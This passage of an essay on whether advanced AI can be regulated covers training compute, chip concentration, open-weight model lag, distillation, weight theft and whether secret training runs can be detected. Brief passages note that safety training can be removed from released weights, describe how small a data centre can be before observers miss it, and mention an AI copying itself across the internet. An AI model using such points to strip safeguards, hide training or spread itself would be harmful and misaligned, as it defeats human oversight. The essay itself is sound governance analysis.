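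In a later revision, Tomasik quoted Sam Altman's view that once governments took superhuman machine intelligence seriously, they were "likely to out-resource any private company". In his March 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called on the United States and all other governments to regulate the development of such machines. He allowed that someone working alone in a garage might build one, but thought a well-resourced group of very clever people was more likely to. Altman was then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and he helped found OpenAI at the end of that year.

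Altman wanted companies to show regulators periodically what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they would have to work on computers cut off from all networks, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and submit parts of their code to outside reviewers. The government would fund groups that complied. He also wanted the first superhuman AI to operate under a rule against harming humanity, but admitted that nobody knew how to implement one, the same weakness Hibbard's proposal had twelve years earlier.

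In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer looked for a form of regulation that did not depend on finding every project. He conceded much of what earlier opponents had said. People could develop AI with little visible infrastructure, in scattered places, from components that others had designed for different purposes, and outsiders might be unable to tell how the result worked. He proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe without forbidding uncertified ones. The makers of a certified system would be liable for harm it caused only if they had been negligent, while the makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be liable for all the damage even if no one had been negligent.

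Under this scheme, companies have a financial reason to go to the regulator, and a developer who stays hidden could owe large damages if something goes wrong. This puts the most pressure on rich companies, the organisations Hibbard had worried about, because they have the most to lose in court. It does least to deter a poor or reckless developer who could never pay. A lawsuit also cannot compensate anyone after a catastrophe that destroys the courts, so Scherer's plan would work best for smaller accidents, after which people could still sue.

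## Does building advanced AI need only a small team and cheap hardware?

Most early opponents of regulation imagined that a few clever people with ordinary computers would build advanced AI. Instead, by the end of 2026 the leading companies were training their models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that drew as much electricity as a city. The early writers went wrong because they mostly asked how much computing it takes to run a mind, and making one takes far more. They did not overestimate how fast chips would improve.

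### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, most of them a little shorter than a word. It compares the model's prediction of each token with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and running the model means applying the formula to new text.

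By a standard rule of thumb, running a model with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6*N* operations per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, about as many as running the finished model on 3*D* tokens.

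Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Running it at 50 tokens a second takes 10¹³ operations a second, a tenth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Training it takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A computer just fast enough to run the model at that speed would need about 19,000 years to train it.

A developer who wanted to train this model in 90 days would need a machine about 77,000 times as fast as that computer. After training, the same machine could in principle run 77,000 copies of the model at once. The Singularity Institute had expected an AI's owner to have such a surplus of computers, but had not expected the surplus to exist because training needs so many. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they all run on cheap models.

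### What the brain comparisons left out

According to *New York Times* figures cited in *AI Loops 101* (2026), by the technology writer Parekh, OpenAI's first GPT model took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ calculations to train in 2018. GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, took nearly 10²⁷, over 50 million times as many. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said its training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*.

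The table compares figures used between 2001 and 2003 with present-day hardware. Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100s, after a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. Google's newer TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many, according to *AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the chips, money and computation behind AI. The last column assumes that every machine always runs at top speed, which real machines never do.

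| Machine or estimate | Operations a second | Time to perform 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| One chip in 2001 | 10⁹ | 32 billion years |
| Moravec's brain estimate | 10¹⁴ | 320,000 years |
| Hibbard's proposed legal limit (2003) | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 years |
| One TPUv7 chip | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 7,000 years |
| Bostrom's brain estimate | 10¹⁷ | 320 years |
| 100,000 H100 chips | 2 × 10²⁰ | 58 days |
| Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis | 3 × 10²¹ | 4 days |

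One TPUv7 is 46 times as fast as Moravec's estimate of the human brain's speed, and 22 of them match Bostrom's estimate. Chips reached these speeds sooner than people expected. The H100 was about 2 million times as fast as a chip from 2001, so speed doubled every year instead of every two. In 2003 Hibbard believed that the chip technology of his day would stop improving at about 10¹² operations a second, and the H100 is 2,000 times as fast as that. These comparisons somewhat overstate modern chips' advantage, because the chips reach their top speeds on very imprecise 8-bit arithmetic.

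Fast hardware alone has not let a hobbyist with one good chip build a mind. The chip can run a capable model, but training a leading one on it would take thousands of years. Yudkowsky had treated brute-force computation as a last resort for people who did not understand intelligence, but the leading AI companies made it their main method.

Even a comparison with the brain's learning would have underestimated the computation needed. Over 20 years, a brain performs 6 × 10²² operations by Moravec's estimate, or 6 × 10²⁵ by Bostrom's. The training run for GPT-6 Astra used between 16 and 16,000 times as many operations.

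### What a leading model costs

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives about 5.2, close to the growth in computation. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth came from higher spending and only one quarter from cheaper computing, on which Yudkowsky's falling line depended.

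Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to track the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive AI training run to date. The record rose from under a million dollars a decade earlier to hundreds of millions by July 2026. It had grown about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or roughly twofold a year, well below the trend of 3.5-fold a year.

One reason for the difference may be that companies now use more of their computing for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used less computation in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5, but probably more on development as a whole, because it ran so many experiments. OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A final run costing $500 million would be about 6 per cent of the 2025 figure.

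The cost of the final training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of being first. The first developer also has to pay for failed experiments, most of which a follower might skip by knowing which methods worked. That would help a small group more than any fall in the price of chips. Epoch AI looked for this effect in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax devoted a larger share of its research computing to final training runs, as expected of a follower, but Z.ai did not. Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive because there were so few companies to compare.

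Total spending on computing is even larger, because it includes running models for customers. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2025 it split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

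Team sizes have not grown nearly as much as hardware requirements. Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models (2025) lists more than 3,000 authors, but the Chinese company DeepSeek listed only about 200 on its report for the R1 model that year. Author lists are a rough measure, since some include everyone who helped and others leave out the people who ran the computers. Still, 200 people is a small team compared with a weapons programme. The early writers were closer to right about team size than about hardware, although 200 people are too many to work secretly in a garage.

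The early dispute over whether AI was a problem of hardware or of insight also has a partial answer. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability by about two thirds each year. If computation grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, then on a logarithmic scale hardware and money account for about three fifths of progress and insight for two fifths. The Singularity Institute was right that insight matters, but the insights have mostly come from organisations with enormous computers on which to test them.

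### Who has the computers

Epoch AI estimated how much computing the five leading developers were using in December 2025, whether they owned the chips or rented them.

| Developer | Computing in use, in H100 equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
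| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million of the 20.2 million H100 equivalents that chip makers had sold by then, or about 30 per cent. Most AI computing therefore goes to other work. Meta and Google, for instance, use a great deal of it to choose advertisements and recommend posts.

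Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. Google had the most, thanks to chips of its own design. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. A government that wanted to know about large training runs could therefore ask the few companies that own the chips as well as the developers that rent them.

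The largest cloud companies are spending at a rate that few governments could match. Their capital spending came to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was on course for $770 billion for the year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Hibbard correctly guessed that wealthy organisations would own the computers, but the guess of $5 billion per computer was too low. Epoch AI estimated that one site, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion.

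More organisations could train a leading model than actually do. According to Epoch AI, training runs longer than about nine months probably waste money. A developer that trained for the full nine months, with chips averaging a third of their top speed, would need about 64,000 H100s to perform 10²⁷ operations. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.9 billion. Dozens of companies and governments have that much money, though no hobbyist does. The world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 would have been enough for more than 300 such clusters.

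These organisations all depend on the same few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make the leading chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that goes beside the processors. China is building a separate supply chain, partly in response to American export controls, but it has far less capacity. Gwern Branwen's argument that regulators could target a few chip factories has held up much better than Yudkowsky's remark about dishwashers.

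### Could inspectors find a training run?

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues drew on this concentration in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy the first two at almost no cost, but computing power comes from physical machines, and the paper lists four properties that make it easier to govern.

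- It is detectable, because large numbers of chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip and a cloud company can refuse to rent one out.
- It is quantifiable, because an inspector can multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran.
- Its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

For the largest projects, the nonprofit Epoch AI now does much of the checking that McGinnis had thought hopeless. It finds sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and often estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. It reports that about 80 per cent of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, followed by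 SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene in Texas with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, because its chips do more computation per watt. The biggest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Epoch AI estimated that its list covered only 26 per cent of the world's AI computing in March 2026, though it thought it had found most of the largest sites. It generally looks for sites that will draw at least 100 megawatts. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, and at that rate a cluster of 64,000 would need about 70 megawatts. A patient developer could therefore repeat the training of GPT-6 Astra at an American site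 too small for Epoch AI's list. The chip seller would notice, and so would the electricity company, since 70 megawatts would supply about 55,000 homes. Detecting a site of this size depends on records that a government, unlike a nonprofit, can demand.

A developer could also divide the work among several sites. Epoch AI expects companies to consider this as they reach the nine-month limit, to get more chips. Dividing the work would also make the sites used for a single training run look like ordinary data centres.

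The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or rank advertisements, so finding the computers does not show what they are being used for. To learn that, inspectors would need access to the owner's records, or monitoring built into the chips, as Hibbard suggested. They would still be in a much better position than McGinnis expected, because they would know which buildings to visit.

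### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Defenders of the early view can reasonably reply that models are expensive when they are at the frontier, and that matching a given level of ability gets cheaper every year. GPT-4 was the most capable model in the world when OpenAI released it in 2023. Less than three years later, Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 training runs on the scale of GPT-4's each month. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to complete more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

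The most widely quoted figure for falling costs is for the price of using a model. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games. The price fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

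Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell between 5-fold and 10-fold a year, while the leading models kept getting more expensive to run. It also cites work showing that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another.

None of these figures measures the cost of building a model, and a company can lower the price of use by spending more on training. By the same rule of thumb, if a developer halves the number of parameters and trains on four times as much text, each token costs half as much to produce, but training costs twice as much. The smaller model may perform as well as the larger one because it has seen more text. A company can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, so part of the cheap model's ability comes from an expensive one. Prices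 also fall when companies accept smaller profits.

How soon a hobbyist could afford to build advanced AI depends on how fast training efficiency improves, which Epoch AI estimates at about threefold a year. If that estimate reflects only better methods, cheaper chips add another 1.49-fold a year, for a total of about 4.5-fold. A capability that costs $1 billion today must become 10,000 times cheaper before someone with $100,000 can afford it. At threefold a year, that takes log 10,000 ÷ log 3, or 8.4 years.

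| Yearly fall in training cost | Years from $1 billion to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 4.5-fold | 3.1 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Tenfold | 2 | 3 | 4 |

On these figures, Yudkowsky's line is still falling, and fast enough to reach a hobbyist within a decade. If it keeps falling 4.5-fold a year, it would reach anyone with $10 million, such as a university department or a small criminal organisation, in about three years.

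The table may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. It counts only computation, but a hobbyist would also need data and skill. Companies keep many of their best methods secret, and some methods may save money only in very large training runs. Efficiency gains could also slow, as price declines do for older capabilities.

However, a single discovery could bring the date forward. Children learn to reason from far less text than a language model needs. If Moravec's estimate is right, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first 20 years, and one TPUv7 at top speed could do that many in about 160 days, so somebody who found a way for a machine to learn as efficiently as a child might need only a few chips. On Bostrom's estimate, the same chip would take about 440 years to match those 20 years. Children also start with brains shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how much computation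 it would take to find an equally good design. But the brain shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible, so the old idea that a small team with the right insight could succeed may still be right, though nothing in the record so far suggests that this is likely.

People don't have to wait for training costs to fall to use AI if a developer has already published a model they can download. According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading models.

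### Where the danger begins

How long the concentration of computing power helps regulators depends on what makes an AI dangerous. If an AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, more people can reach that level every year, and controls on computing only delay this. If an AI is dangerous because it is more capable than everyone else's, the danger stays with the owners of the largest computers, and a government can keep finding them.

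A model that could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus poses a fixed danger. It would be just as useful to the amateur in ten years, however capable other models had become, unless people had built better defences by then. By contrast, an AI that would give a country enough military power to disarm its rivals today may be useless for that purpose once the rivals have a better one.

On present trends, a hobbyist with a fixed budget eventually gains every capability but falls further behind the leaders. Better methods and cheaper chips help the hobbyist and a large company at the same rate, but the company also increases its spending. If costs fall 4.5-fold a year and the leaders' spending grows 3.5-fold, each year's leading model takes about ten months longer to reach the hobbyist than the previous year's did. If spending only doubles each year, as Poleg's record suggests, the delay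 grows by between five and six months a year.

This gap cannot keep widening forever. If the cost of a $1 billion training run grew 3.5-fold a year for 8.4 years, it would exceed $36 trillion. Epoch AI points out that the top developers have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they have most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. When the leaders' spending levels off, the hobbyist will stop falling further behind, but that alone would not let the hobbyist catch up.

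A fixed legal limit on training compute will also apply to more developers over time. The first model to take more than 10²⁶ operations to train appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator can raise the limit each year and keep watching a few companies, which makes sense if the danger comes from whichever models are most advanced at the time. But if models become dangerous at a fixed amount of compute, raising the limit would exempt models the law was meant to cover, so the regulator would have to supervise a growing number of developers instead. Yudkowsky's argument about the hundredth group that ignores a treaty would then apply again.

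Under his own classification, the answer depends on the situation. If the first AI past some threshold decides the future, as he thought most likely, the size of today's training runs helps regulators, because that AI will probably belong to a large company whose buildings satellites can see. What a hobbyist can do eight years later hardly matters. But if one hostile AI could cause a catastrophe even when friendly ones tried to stop it, the hobbyist matters as much as the company, and the concentration of AI development in large companies only postpones the problem. The delay could still be very valuable, because eight years is long enough to build defences or negotiate a treaty if people use the time to do so.

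Experiments could settle parts of this disagreement. In computer security, researchers could give attackers a model of fixed ability, let defenders use the best one available, and repeat the contest every year. If the attackers succeeded less and less often, the danger would come from whoever had the most capable models. One reason to expect this is that a defender with a better model can find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Biology looks less hopeful, since nobody can repair human bodies as quickly as software. Researchers there could measure how much a given model helps untrained people with the hard steps of laboratory work, and how long it takes to develop and distribute a vaccine or a filter against the resulting pathogen.

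The danger that most concerned Yudkowsky was AI improving itself. To study this, researchers could give the same capable model different amounts of computing power and measure how much progress it makes in designing better AI. If progress falls roughly in proportion to computing power, a small group that obtains a powerful model still won't be able to improve it quickly. If the model does nearly as well with a few chips as with 100,000, large computers will have been necessary only to build the first such AI, and a small team with cheap hardware could continue improving it.

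## Can AI software be controlled once it exists?

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous computer, but the product is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. Opponents of regulation concluded that a government had to act before somebody built the first AGI or not at all. Their conclusion largely holds for models whose developers publish them, but the companies with the most capable models keep the files on their own machines. Other developers then publish models of similar ability, usually within three to ten months, so keeping a model private only delays the spread of its abilities.

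### The fight over encryption

In the 1990s the United States tried and failed to restrict strong encryption, software that scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. American law classed it as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann published PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Officials treated putting it on the internet as exporting it and investigated him for three years. Zimmermann later said that anything published there goes everywhere "like a dandelion in the wind".

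He also applied for a licence to export PGP's code as a printed book. As BRG's *Pretty, Pretty, Pretty Good Privacy* explains, the Constitution protected the book, so officials would almost certainly have to allow its export. They would then struggle to explain why sending the same text electronically was a crime. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules themselves. The government told him he had to register as an arms dealer before putting his encryption program online, and he sued, arguing that this violated his right to free speech. *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1999) reported that in May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a lower court's ruling against the export laws. The appeals court later withdrew its decision to rehear the case, but the Commerce Department loosened the rules in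 January 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001), the new policy appeared to satisfy industry, though privacy groups still worried about surveillance.

Copying alone did not make the government give up its controls on encryption. The academic history *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes the controls as "increasingly ineffective" at stopping its spread by the early 1990s, but officials kept them for most of the decade. They gave way after losing in court and facing years of pressure from companies that wanted to sell encryption abroad.

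PGP is also an imperfect precedent for AI. It ran on an ordinary home computer, so a single copy abroad was enough to defeat the policy. Its author wanted it to spread, whereas a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model usually wants to keep it private, so a law against publishing the model would often require only what the company already does.

Singularitarians began writing about regulation just as the government gave up trying to control encryption, but they mostly compared AI with nuclear weapons. Hibbard did mention cryptography, but only as an example of government power, since the government had seized research in the field in the 1970s.

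### What a copy contains

Anyone who has a model's parameters, also called its weights, and the much smaller program that runs them has a working model. The training method can spread separately, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Someone who copies the model does not get the developer's training data, staff or chips.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fit on one hard disk. Someone with a gigabit connection could download them in about six hours.

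Running the model takes more equipment. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 35 of them just to hold the weights. At the $30,000 a chip assumed earlier, they would cost about $1 million. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the number of chips, usually with some loss of quality.

But a user can rent the chips. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that, at advertised prices, running a long simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The need for expensive chips therefore does little to stop one person from using a published model.

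It matters more to someone who wants to run a very large number of AI agents. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a copied model uses 50 billion per token, and each agent produces 50 tokens a second. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, each agent needs 5 × 10¹² operations a second, so an H100 averaging a third of its top speed could support about 130 agents. A million agents would need about 7,500 chips, costing $225 million and drawing about 8 megawatts. Satellites might miss a site that small, but the chip supplier would know about it.

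An AI's size also limits where it can copy itself. Yudkowsky imagined the first AI taking over the computers on the internet, but few of those computers could hold more than a small fraction of a model the size of Kimi K3. A smaller model could spread more easily.

### How far behind are the published models?

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers use it over the internet. Analysts measure the gap between the two by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses one index of general ability for this, and Epoch AI uses another. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared one model with earlier closed ones in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). AISI tested computer-security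 skills, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
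| CAISI, July 2026 | Computer security, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

In AISI's tests of open models from most of 2025, the lag in computer security had been 6 to 10 months.

Open models may look better than they are on tests with published questions, because developers can tune their models to those questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. The lag behind the best models in existence is therefore probably longer than most figures in the table.

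A downloaded copy also falls further behind the leading models over time. When Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026, Raschka put it 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. By 3 December, with its weights unchanged, it was 93 days behind. Its users could train it further for their own purposes, but to keep up with the leading companies they would need someone to keep publishing better models.

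### After release

The early argument was right about models whose weights are public. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI writes that these options are "lost permanently" once the weights are public. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people who have the weights can often train it to stop refusing.

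A published model becomes still harder to remove once ordinary businesses adopt it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The main reasons were that the models are cheap, easy to adapt and competitive with leading American systems. A company can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

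The investigators looked closely at Airbnb and DoorDash. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each, and estimated that replacing one could take six months. Neither company had paid the developers anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use these models.

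The committees' Republican chairmen compared US companies' use of Chinese models to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported their warning that removing Chinese models could also take years and cost billions. Their objection was to China's influence, however, and they also called for a national effort to build American models that companies could download and adapt, which would increase the number of models that could not be recalled.

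A dangerous ability spread this way in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written about five months later, reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the House committee notes that a US government agency judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in this field.

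Anthropic gave defenders several extra months by limiting access instead of publishing the weights. How much this helped depends on how many of the flaws they repaired in that time. Criminals had already begun to use open models. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 used a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

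### Distillation

Some of a closed model's abilities can spread even if nobody obtains its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model questions, keeps the useful answers and trains another model on them. The developer pays for each answer once and can reuse it indefinitely. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train an Alibaba model. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes the case.

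In September 2026 three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from the models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but said it was the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. In July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice.

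Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's general index, close to the 150 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one eleventh of its figure for GPT-5, which it labels speculative. Distillation could explain the difference, but so could better methods. The amount of text taken doesn't show which explanation is right either. Billions of tokens are a small share of the trillions in a large model's training data, but a few well-chosen examples can teach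 a skill that a large amount of ordinary text does not.

Researchers could get a better answer by training two copies of the same model with equal computing power, one with a stronger model's answers in its training data and one without. A large difference in the results would mean that American companies could widen the gap by detecting and blocking distillation. They could not block it completely, because rivals learn from the same answers that customers pay for. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that American government plans would worry China's laboratories much.

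Distillation is better suited to following a leading developer than to overtaking one. The Reuters review found that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied too heavily on it would remain dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, when somebody posted them publicly about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers.

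Weights that never leave a company's own machines are easier to protect. One defence takes advantage of their size by limiting how fast data can leave those machines. At one megabyte a second, copying out all the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3 would take about a month, which gives guards time to notice. Ordinary answers are text and need far less capacity, though a busy service needs a higher limit than a small one.

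In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND described five levels of security, from measures that would stop amateurs to measures that might stop the most capable states. RAND thought the highest level would take much more investment over several years to reach. A company can therefore make theft by criminals unlikely, but it would be unwise to assume that a determined government would fail. A spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so theft by a state would not necessarily make the model available to everyone.

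### What governments can still control

Before release, a government can deal with a known company that has the only copy of the weights. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. PGP's author had put his program online before officials could debate its release. A government can also require the company to check who its customers are, report misuse or suspend the service. The claim that software escapes control as soon as it exists is therefore wrong for closed models, as long as their owners keep the weights secure.

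After a model is released, the remaining controls work best on large users. A cloud company can refuse to run the model for its customers, and a government can forbid banks, hospitals or its own contractors to use it. The developer keeps some influence because customers want its next version. The House committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. None of this would stop a criminal who needs only one copy.

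The premise is therefore strongest for dangers that a few people could cause with a published model, and weak for those that require the newest model or a large number of agents. It matters least in a hard takeoff, because the first AI would determine the outcome before rivals had published anything comparable.

The three to ten months that rivals take to catch up also depend on people's decisions. Only a handful of developers, most of them Chinese, publish models close to the frontier, and the lag would grow if they stopped. A single government can't make them all stop unless they are all within its jurisdiction, but it could use the delay to prepare. To judge whether the delay is long enough, defenders could count how many of the serious flaws found by a closed model are still unrepaired when an equally capable open model appears.

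Researchers could also test whether release must be irreversible in practice. A developer could try to leave a dangerous skill out of a model, instead of training the model to refuse to use it. Independent testers would then try to restore the skill, using the model's weights and a fixed budget. If restoring it cost nearly as much as training a new model, a developer could publish the weights without giving the skill to everyone who downloaded them.

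## Do restrictions drive AI research underground or abroad?

More, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky predicted that a ban would push AI research into hiding or into other countries, where less careful people would continue it. No government has banned the development of advanced AI, so nobody has tested the prediction directly. The closest test is the American attempt since October 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China. Smugglers got hundreds of thousands of chips past the controls, but China still has only a small share of the world's AI computing power. AI companies have often warned that regulation would make them leave, but very few have left.

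### What a hidden project would have to conceal

Anyone training a model like GPT-6 Astra in secret would have to hide tens of thousands of chips, the building and power supply they need, and probably hundreds of staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. It also says that spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews could help governments check for secret projects.

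In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre must be before outsiders can't find it. The best clue from above is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites use the same coolers as hospitals and hotels. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that chips average a third of their top speed.

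| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Operations in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
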